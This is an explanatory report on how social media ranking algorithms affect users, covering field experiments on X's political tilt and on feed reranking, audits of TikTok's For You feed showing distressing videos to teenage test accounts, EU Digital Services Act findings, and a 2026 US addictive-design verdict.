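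Followed accounts probably do not explain the whole effect. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share with an unfavourable or neutral view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. Even if every new follower had changed their mind, they would account for only half of that rise. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and both estimates are imprecise, but some of the change probably came directly from posts in the For You feed by accounts that users did not follow.

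The loss of news could also have affected users' opinions, because it was the largest change in the feed, but the other half of the experiment gives some reason to doubt this. People who switched to the chronological feed saw considerably more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, and their opinions stayed the same.

The experiment did not test whether the effect of switching the algorithm on lasts after it is switched off again, because the newly switched group was still using it at the second survey. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts, based on a different group who had used the algorithm for a long time and then stopped. A direct test would put some of the 580 back on their old feed and survey them again months later.

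### How much weight the result can bear

The participants who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to leave X's default feed. They were also slightly older, whiter and better educated than other participants, and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such traits, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who leave the default because they like to be in control might also react more strongly to strangers' posts, and that difference, rather than the algorithm, would then explain the asymmetry.

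The group was also small, and several of the intervals come close to zero. The true increase in the share who objected to the investigations of Trump could plausibly be from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, and the increase for Republican priorities could be from 0.7 to 8.7. The evidence for an effect on the index is stronger, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance in only about 4 of 1,000 such experiments if the algorithm had no effect. But that effect could plausibly be as small as 0.04 SD, which would be hard to notice in politics, or as large as 0.21 SD, which would be substantial.

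About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The browser extension, which could observe the setting directly, found 89% among those who used it. Such lapses usually shrink an intention-to-treat effect, so they don't suggest that the reported shifts are too large. Dropout could be a bigger problem, because about 18% of those who finished the first survey never completed the second, and people who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have biased their estimates and concluded that it does not explain them.

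The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely moved, even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in their feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%. The sample is too small to be sure of this difference between the groups. If it is real, the feed made people who were already receptive more conservative and did little to convert opponents.

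Outside experts mostly praised the experiment but disagreed about how to interpret it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi called it one of the most rigorous independent field experiments on feeds so far. He thinks opinions changed as a by-product of ranking posts by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts in that setting and could favour other views elsewhere. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only the finished feeds, so it could not distinguish a by-product from a deliberate choice. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, among other things.

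Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, pointed out that a seven-week study cannot show the effects of years of use. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán added that the effect might fade or grow with time, and that the study covers only people who already used X often. Belén Laspra, a philosopher, told Science Media Centre Spain that the results do not demonstrate mass manipulation. She still considers them important because about 21% of American adults, roughly 54 million people, use X, and because journalists and politicians pass on what they read there to everyone else. The measured shift should not be multiplied by 54 million, because most users already have the algorithmic feed and the experiment measured what happened to the minority who had avoided it.

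A shift to the right, like a shift to the left, is not in itself a harm. People can have good reasons to change their minds about inflation or a foreign war, and Gauthier and colleagues did not ask participants how they had formed their new opinions or whether they were glad of them. It is more concerning that the feed replaced more than half of the posts from news organizations, and that users in Milli and colleagues' study did not want the political tweets the algorithm picked, though neither fact proves that anyone was misled.

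X has also changed a great deal since 2023. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment began. The company has since replaced the ranking model, lowered the weight of an ordinary reply and given friends' posts a large bonus. The study that used AI agents found a similar tilt to the right in November 2024, which suggests that at least this part of the pattern lasted beyond the summer of 2023. But its data also predate the Grok-based system that X published in January 2026. The bonus for friends' posts should leave less room for provocative strangers, including the activists whom people in the experiment began to follow, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment on the new feed to check.

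## Experiments that reorder feeds to reduce hostility

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offers, and the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 could test only changes that the company was willing to make. Neither group could take an ordinary feed and reduce the hostility in it. Researchers can now do this with a browser extension, a small program that, like an ad blocker, alters a web page before the user sees it.

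### How an extension reorders a feed

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers can reorder X feeds without the platform's cooperation, and provides working code. Participants give their consent and install a browser extension. When they open X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts that X's server sends and forwards them to the researchers' server. Software there picks out the relevant posts, such as political ones, and a language model scores each of them for a trait such as hostility. The server returns a new order, which the browser displays in place of X's. Because participants use their own accounts, they see posts that the platform chose for them, which was not possible in Liu and colleagues' imitation of YouTube.

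The extension can rearrange only what the platform has already sent. It can easily move a post down by holding it back until the user has scrolled, say, 100 posts further. Moving posts up is harder because a platform that selects for engagement may never send the calmer ones, so researchers have to bring some in from elsewhere. An inserted post also needs working buttons, or people may behave differently. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system for Reddit that displays invented posts and stops participants' votes and comments from reaching the real site. In a test with 219 people, the type of post made no significant difference to how they perceived it.

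Many browser extensions stop working when a site changes the structure of its pages. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to repair itself. Extensions also don't cover phone apps, where most people use social media.

### Ten days on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used an extension on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. These posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds at the start, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms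 Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which also gives the figures below.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarizing posts far down the feeds of the treated group. In the other, with 529 people, it added polarizing posts from other participants' feeds that matched the reader's politics. Everyone had an unchanged feed for three days, and the treated groups then had an altered one for seven.

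| Difference from control group | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polarizing posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
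| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Answers are on scales from 0 to 100, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The interval for each day-after result only just excludes zero, but the results are more convincing together. If polarizing posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both produce differences this large in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 attempts. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

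It is harder to explain why removing nine-tenths of the polarizing posts reduced hostility about as much as adding a quarter more increased it. The added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they came from strangers' feeds, or the true effects may differ in size and the experiments were too imprecise to show it.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the shift to three years of rising polarization in the United States. They don't show how long it lasts, since the final survey took place the day after the experiment. The emotional effects seem to have been brief. People reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the groups did not differ significantly when the final survey asked about their emotions on social media over the past week.

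The 2020 Meta experiments found no such change in feelings, possibly because they left most of the hostility in place. Moving like-minded sources down the feed, for example, reduced uncivil posts only slightly. Piccardi and colleagues measured polarizing posts rather than uncivil ones, but they made a much larger cut, from roughly 11% of the feed to 1%. Their participants had fairly political feeds and agreed to use X every day and only in a browser, so the result may not apply to people who rarely see politics. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker add that what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok.

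It is less clear whether reducing hostility in feeds also reduces engagement. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

"We didn't remove anything", Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, explaining that removing posts might raise concerns about censorship. But a demoted post is still hard to find, and the score measures the attitudes a post expresses, not whether its claims are true. Even a correct warning that a candidate will ignore an election result could score highly. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. This helps the experiment,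 because people who can't tell what has changed are less likely to give the answers they think researchers want. But a platform that changed its users' feelings without telling them would invite the complaint that Facebook faced in 2014, even if it aimed to make people less hostile.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, and expert judges helped select three. They added two of their own that use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the work. Each of the 9,386 participants saw either one of these five rankings or the platforms' normal feeds.

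| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Lower, not significant |
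| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Diverse Approval is the clearest example of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people who usually disagree both value. X uses the same idea in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts. In the experiment, a language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified only if both ratings were at least 3, and its bridging score was the lower of the two. A post rated 5 and 2 would not qualify, even though its average is above 3. The researchers did not systematically check the model's estimates, so the ranking may not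 have favoured posts that both parties actually like.

The two Jigsaw rankings instead look for a constructive tone. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The two subtracted terms cover negative traits such as insults, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a thoughtful but insulting post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 for each negative term, while a milder post scores 0.4 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the insulting post first. The full formula gives the insulting post 0.1 and the milder post 0.3, so the milder post comes first.

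Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a person from the median to a point where about 51% of people are more polarized. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, which is about how much it has recently grown every two and a half years in America. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 points on X, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, and part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmth towards their own. Feelings towards opponents therefore changed less than in Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment. It's also debatable whether liking one's own side less is an improvement.

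Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not measurably change. Even Add News did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, so it probably did not reduce polarization by making them better informed.

Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best, even for holding attention. The extension could not measure time spent on phones, though, so some people may have moved their scrolling from one device to the other.

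Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content they considered bad for the world. The combined index fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts they may have valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience.

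### Dropout, desktop use and pooling

Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. The early losses cannot have been a reaction to the new rankings, because everyone's feed was unchanged for at least the first 14 days. The new rankings could have caused later losses, but people with altered feeds completed the surveys at about the same rate as the control group. The comparison between groups therefore looks fair, but the results are less certain to apply to the people who left or to the general public. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to find this sample, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

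By the last survey, most participants had used a new ranking for between three and four and a half months, less than the six months given in the published description of the experiment. The two Jigsaw rankings began in early September and the other three in October, reaching Facebook on 21 October. This is still far longer than ten days, and Stray and colleagues argue that users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. They did not test whether the effect lasts after people stop using the extension.

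To qualify, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. A participant who did the other 70% on a phone saw the altered feed less than a third of the time, which probably weakened the effect. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had agreed to use X only in the browser, which may partly explain their larger effect.

Stray and colleagues registered in advance that they would pool all five rankings for their main analysis. Pooling makes the estimate more precise and prevents researchers from picking out the best result afterwards. But the pooled figure averages the effects of five different treatments, so it is evidence about whether informed researchers can design rankings that reduce polarization, and gives little guidance on which one a company should adopt. Only about 530 people per ranking answered the last survey, and the two Jigsaw rankings were not statistically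 distinguishable from each other, although only one of them had a significant effect on its own.

The team also registered ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. If reordering had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result passing the 5% threshold that the polarization finding met. All five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, which makes a fluke less likely. The 2020 Meta experiments could have missed an effect this small, since their margins of error were about 0.03 SD. Other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, mostly single sessions, have shifted feelings by 5.4 points on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But the effect of a single session may wear off, and such sessions are hard to give to millions of people, while a company can run a new ranking for all its users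 indefinitely.

### What ranking teaches people to post

These experiments changed what a few thousand people read but had almost no effect on what everyone else wrote. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary published in the *HKS Misinformation Review* on 19 November, argues that research on readers' beliefs therefore misses a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson calls this a "selection environment". On this view, ranking can do serious damage even when experiments find little short-term persuasion. Munger also expects the main effects to be on producers, based on a model of supply and demand.

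An experiment that reorders feeds can underestimate a ranking's effect if the ranking has also changed what people post. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of posts are hostile before a platform adopts a ranking that doubles their share of the feed. Over several years, people notice what spreads, and the hostile share of new posts rises to 20%. The ranked feed is then 40% hostile and a chronological feed 20%, so an experiment comparing them finds a difference of 20 percentage points. If the platform had never adopted the ranking, only 10% of the feed would be hostile, so the full effect is 30 points.

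The argument holds only if ranking rewards hostility, and most of the evidence suggests that it does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were particularly effective at drawing comments and angry reactions. Milli and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplifies angry and hostile tweets. Piccardi and colleagues' data support the argument less well. Their participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with polarizing political posts than with moderate ones. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that some of the reward may go to political content in general rather than to hostility.

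There is also some evidence that people who post respond to such rewards, including the Polish party's complaint to Facebook and the former social media producer's account of posting divisive content. Stray and colleagues cite a study by Garz and Szucs of political news on Facebook as a further sign that producers adapt. This evidence makes it plausible that producers learn from these rewards, but it doesn't show how much of a platform's overall hostility comes from ranking. Politicians may also have become more aggressive because of elections, rivals or television.

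In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified hostile and moralizing political posts, and that the redesigned feed reduced this amplification without spoiling people's experience. Brady and colleagues argue that such amplification distorts people's beliefs about how others discuss politics.

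A person who thinks insults are normal may start to write them. In the peer reviews published with Brady and colleagues' paper, one referee warned that exposure to toxic posts could change the norm itself as well as people's beliefs about it. Another pointed out that the plan relied on new, anonymous accounts without participants' friends or family, so people had less reason than usual to worry about their reputation. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment used their own accounts and showed no significant change in how many posts or replies they wrote, but a week may be too short for habits to change.

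Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. They argue that less polarized users like and share less polarizing posts, and that politicians and journalists would adapt to a ranking that favoured constructive posts. This is reasonable, but their design could not measure it. Posters might equally learn to imitate whatever the software ranks highly. The team had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had ranked by it, people might have learned to write longer comments without being more thoughtful.

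The team also recorded 1.2 million of the participants' posts and comments, and plans to report their toxicity in a companion study. That study could show whether a calmer feed makes ordinary users write more calmly, but not how a politician or publisher would respond, because nearly all of their followers kept the old ranking. To find that out, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities, including the people who post and most of their audience, and compare them with similar communities over many months. Piccardi and colleagues' guide lists this kind of experiment among those a browser extension cannot run.

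## TikTok's For You feed and distressing content

A browser extension can reorder a feed on a computer, but most people watch TikTok on a phone. Outside researchers can instead set up test accounts to see what its For You feed recommends. Amnesty International and the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, have used such accounts to find out what TikTok shows a teenager who lingers on sad videos. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that the feed breaks EU law because of what it recommends to such viewers.

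### What the feed learns from watching

TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so every second of viewing is evidence about that video alone. A feed of short text posts shows several at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a user has stopped to read. Watching a TikTok video to the end or replaying it suggests interest, and swiping away at once suggests none. The user doesn't have to like, follow or search for anything. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more, according to a European Commission press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

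Viewing time doesn't show why someone kept watching, so a teenager who can't look away from a sad video may get more like it. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, described this in Amnesty International's *Driven Into the Darkness* (2023). He said a video that catches your attention comes back "even if you don't like it". He estimated that when he felt low, about 80% of what he saw related to mental health.

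An invented example shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose 5% of the videos in a feed are sad, and a user watches each of them for 20 seconds and every other video for 10. If the feed fills each new batch in proportion to the viewing time in the last one, and s is the current share of sad videos, then

new share = 2s / (1 + s)

The share of sad videos rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46% after four batches, although the user has only watched some videos twice as long as others. A limit on repetition, such as capping sad videos at 10% of the feed, would end the growth with the second batch.

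TikTok says it has a limit of this kind. Its "dispersion" models are supposed to avoid showing series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that may cause problems when watched repeatedly. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

### What the test accounts saw

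For its 2023 report, Amnesty International worked with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics. They set up 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and used 31 in the analysis. The accounts ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. They followed four scrolling patterns to show different levels of interest in mental health, replaying videos with certain words or hashtags and skipping the rest. Researchers also ran three accounts by hand, in the United States, Kenya and the Philippines.

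A second investigation, Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), took place in France. A researcher ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds for three to four hours each, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. The team then had new automated accounts replay parts of one account's viewing history, watching the same videos for the same lengths of time. After a 30-minute wait, the team collected at least 201 recommendations per account without sending TikTok any further signals, so the feed was responding to a fixed history during the measurement.

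The Molly Rose Foundation is named after Molly Russell, a British girl who died in 2017 at the age of 14. For the foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers used accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK. They spent several months looking at posts with hashtags linked to suicide, self-harm and depression, which signalled an interest in these subjects to the feed. In May and June 2025 they watched 342 videos that TikTok recommended and 300 that Instagram recommended.

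| Test accounts | What they did | Distressing share of TikTok's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated, US and Kenya, 2023 | Replayed videos on mental health, an hour a day for ten days | 17% in the first hour, 44% in the tenth |
| Run by hand, Philippines, 2023 | Replayed videos on mental health for an hour | 58% from the 12th minute |
| Run by hand, France, 2025 | Watched videos on sadness or mental health twice, skipped others | Up to half after 15–20 minutes |
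| Automated, France, 2025 | Copied a history with 4.9% sad videos | Almost 13% |
| Automated, France, 2025 | Copied a history with 7.6% sad videos | 16% |
| UK, 2025 | Engaged with posts on suicide, self-harm and depression for months | 96% |

In the 2023 audit, accounts with an interest in mental health received roughly ten times as many potentially harmful videos after five or six hours as accounts without one. In France, all three manually run accounts received sad videos in the first five minutes, before they had shown any preference. Two received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours. Amnesty International saw no sign that TikTok interrupted the sequence, and none of the videos seemed to come from mental health professionals.

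The sad videos that the automated French accounts received had fewer views than the harmless ones. This suggests the feed was matching videos to the account rather than just recommending popular ones. Self-harm material increased less than sad material in these tests. Together, the two kinds made up at most 21.4% of an account's recommendations.

The 96% figure from the UK needs more caution. The Molly Rose Foundation used a broad definition of harmful content, which included themes of hopelessness and misery that pose a risk mainly in large amounts. According to The Media Leader's *Molly Russell charity CEO*, 55% of the TikTok videos the foundation counted as harmful referred to suicide or self-harm. That is about 53% of all the videos the accounts watched. The researchers also used a feedback feature to tell TikTok that they liked some of this material, and TikTok told them to expect more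 of it for 30 days. Their test is good evidence that TikTok's safeguards did not stop a 15-year-old's account from filling up with such videos. It provides little evidence of how easily a user's feed fills up this way through watching alone, which the French tests measured better.

### From test accounts to teenagers

TikTok has repeatedly disputed findings like these and pointed to its content rules and user tools, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* by Amnesty International's Dittmer (2026). The tools include an option to refresh the feed, and TikTok redirects some searches to sources of help. But the audits found runs of sad videos on accounts registered to teenagers, for whom TikTok's youth protections should have been active.

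A better objection is that no real teenager behaves like a test account. Replaying every sad video and skipping everything else for three hours shows a much narrower interest than also stopping for football and recipes. Both organizations acknowledge that their accounts don't represent typical users. But the tests can also understate how much distressing content a real teenager would see, because a teenager may like, save and comment on videos, which sends TikTok stronger signals than the automated accounts did.

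The copied histories partly address the objection, because sad videos made up only 4.9% of the videos in one of them and the feed still responded strongly. With 402 recommendations from two accounts, the 13% figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points if each video counts as an independent draw, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. However, the copies also reproduced the original account's skipping, so sad videos must have taken up more than 4.9% of the viewing time, which the feed learns from. The feed may have been matching the account's viewing more than amplifying it. Amnesty International also notes that 12 automated accounts are a small sample.

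The audits don't measure how many people encounter such runs of videos. The Harris Institute polled 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25 for Amnesty International in late 2024, and more than half said they were often exposed to disturbing content on social networks. About 69% had tried to avoid toxic content, but only one in five said they had succeeded. These answers cover all platforms and include content such as idealized bodies, so they can't be used as an estimate for TikTok. Viewing histories donated by a representative sample of teenagers would be better evidence. TikTok lets users download their histories, and researchers could count how often, for example, ten distressing videos appear within an hour.

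Exposure alone doesn't prove harm, because people who are already depressed may seek out sad videos, and some find comfort or company in them. Maëlle, an 18-year-old whom Amnesty International interviewed, was struggling after being bullied at school when she installed TikTok in early 2021 to share funny videos with a friend. A recurring sad song led her to darker material. She found the comments worse than the videos, because some encouraged people to hurt themselves. Her account is good evidence of how she experienced the feed, but it can't show how she would have been without it.

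The Molly Rose Foundation writes that technology plays a role in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19. The research behind this figure recorded suicide-related internet use, but such use does not establish that the internet contributed to each death. The foundation acknowledges that the strength of any causal link is unknown. It also cites a systematic review of research on self-harm images online, which found some protective effects but mainly harmful ones.

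A coroner concluded that social media had contributed to Molly Russell's death. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm, or roughly 11 a day. Meta called the content she saw "nuanced and complicated", and said it was important to let people express suicidal thoughts online. Amnesty International compares the 13% with the share of such content its automated accounts received on TikTok. The comparison shows that a feed can be mostly harmless and still contain a lot of distressing material, but a single death cannot establish how much of that material is dangerous.

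TikTok may hold better evidence of its feed's effects than any outsider. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to that report, Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026. If TikTok assigned the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how much the changes reduced exposure. With records of users' well-being, the same comparison could also test for harm. The group's existence shows that TikTok knew about the risk and had a countermeasure, but it doesn't prove that the changes worked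 or would have saved Nasca.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to mental health and to minors, and to consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to infer things such as a person's interests.

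A feed without profiling could not detect that a user lingers on sad videos. But the Act lets platforms keep the personalized feed as the default, so users have to know about the alternative and choose it. Almost half of the young people in the French poll did not know that platforms personalize what they see, including 64% of those aged 13 to 15. Articles 34 and 35 apply to the default feed, so they matter more for these users.

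TikTok acknowledged the problem, which it calls "concentrated content", in its 2025 risk assessment, writing that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. It grouped this risk with others, such as dangerous challenges and contact between users, and rated the group's overall risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

Isola finds the evidence for the lower rating weak. TikTok relied partly on figures for the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that the rules allow, so removal figures don't show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme. It would be more useful to measure how often, and for how long, users get harmful runs of videos with and without the safeguard.

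Reporting individual videos doesn't solve the problem either. Laetitia, a French mother, told Amnesty International that she spent six months reporting videos after learning what her daughter had been watching. She said that in 90% of cases, TikTok replied that the video broke no rules.

### The Commission's findings in 2026

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's provisional case against a company. The company can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which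 would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

On 6 February 2026, the Commission published the first of the year's findings on design, which concerned features that keep people on TikTok whatever they are watching. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The Commission objected that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

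On 10 July the European Commission made a similar case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Instagram and Facebook to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make their recommenders "less engagement-oriented". Stanciuc (2026), in The Next Web, puts the maximum fine at about $12 billion. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis "contestable" and the finding mainly strategic and symbolic. The Act doesn't mention infinite scroll, so the Commission has to show that such features create a systemic risk and that Meta has done too little about it.

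The finding of 6 November deals with what TikTok recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission argues that endless, repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Officials told Martin that investigators had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the case was about repeated exposure, not whether the videos should be removed.

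The Commission concluded that TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. Dispersion doesn't sufficiently reduce repetition, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button loses its effect over time because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. These conclusions match what Amnesty International observed in France, but outsiders can't fully check them because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

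Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or to reduce it effectively. It doesn't need to prove that the videos made anyone ill, so TikTok could lose the case while scientists still disagree about how much harm the feed does.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on preferences that users state, for example by disabling viewing time as a signal. This would break the loop in the invented feed above, because the user only watched. It would not protect users like Maëlle, who told Amnesty International that she liked videos about self-harm to encourage the people in them. A feed that learned only from likes would still have shown her more. TikTok would also lose its main way of learning about people who rarely press any button, so their feeds might suit them less well. It could instead ignore viewing time only for sensitive subjects,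 but it would then have to classify those videos reliably.

According to Dittmer, TikTok had not yet formally responded to the rabbit hole finding in mid-November 2026. Reuters reported that TikTok could be fined in 2027 unless it resolves the issue. Companies can also settle by making binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 over advertising transparency. The rabbit hole finding, the February finding and a July 2026 finding on the protection of minors all belong to proceedings that the Commission opened in February 2024. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024 and is still investigating whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders also create rabbit holes.

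## The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube had harmed one young woman, and awarded her $6 million. Someone who sues over an injury in the United States has to prove that the company harmed her in particular, whereas the European Commission can fine a platform over its design without proving that the design made anyone ill. Thousands of families have filed suits similar to the young woman's. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that lets both sides see how a jury responds to their arguments and may lead to a broader settlement, according to the Associated Press's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

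### Kaley's case

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. She said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. She sued four companies in 2023, but TikTok and Snap settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*.

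Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which removes the stopping point at the end of a page. They argued that these features make use longer and less intentional (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). They also showed the jury internal documents, including one in which Meta staff wrote that winning over teenagers meant bringing them in as "tweens". Mark Zuckerberg replied that young users' safety had always been a priority, and asked why people who were not having a good experience would "keep using the product" (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). One answer is that many people use their phones more than they would choose to, as the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests.

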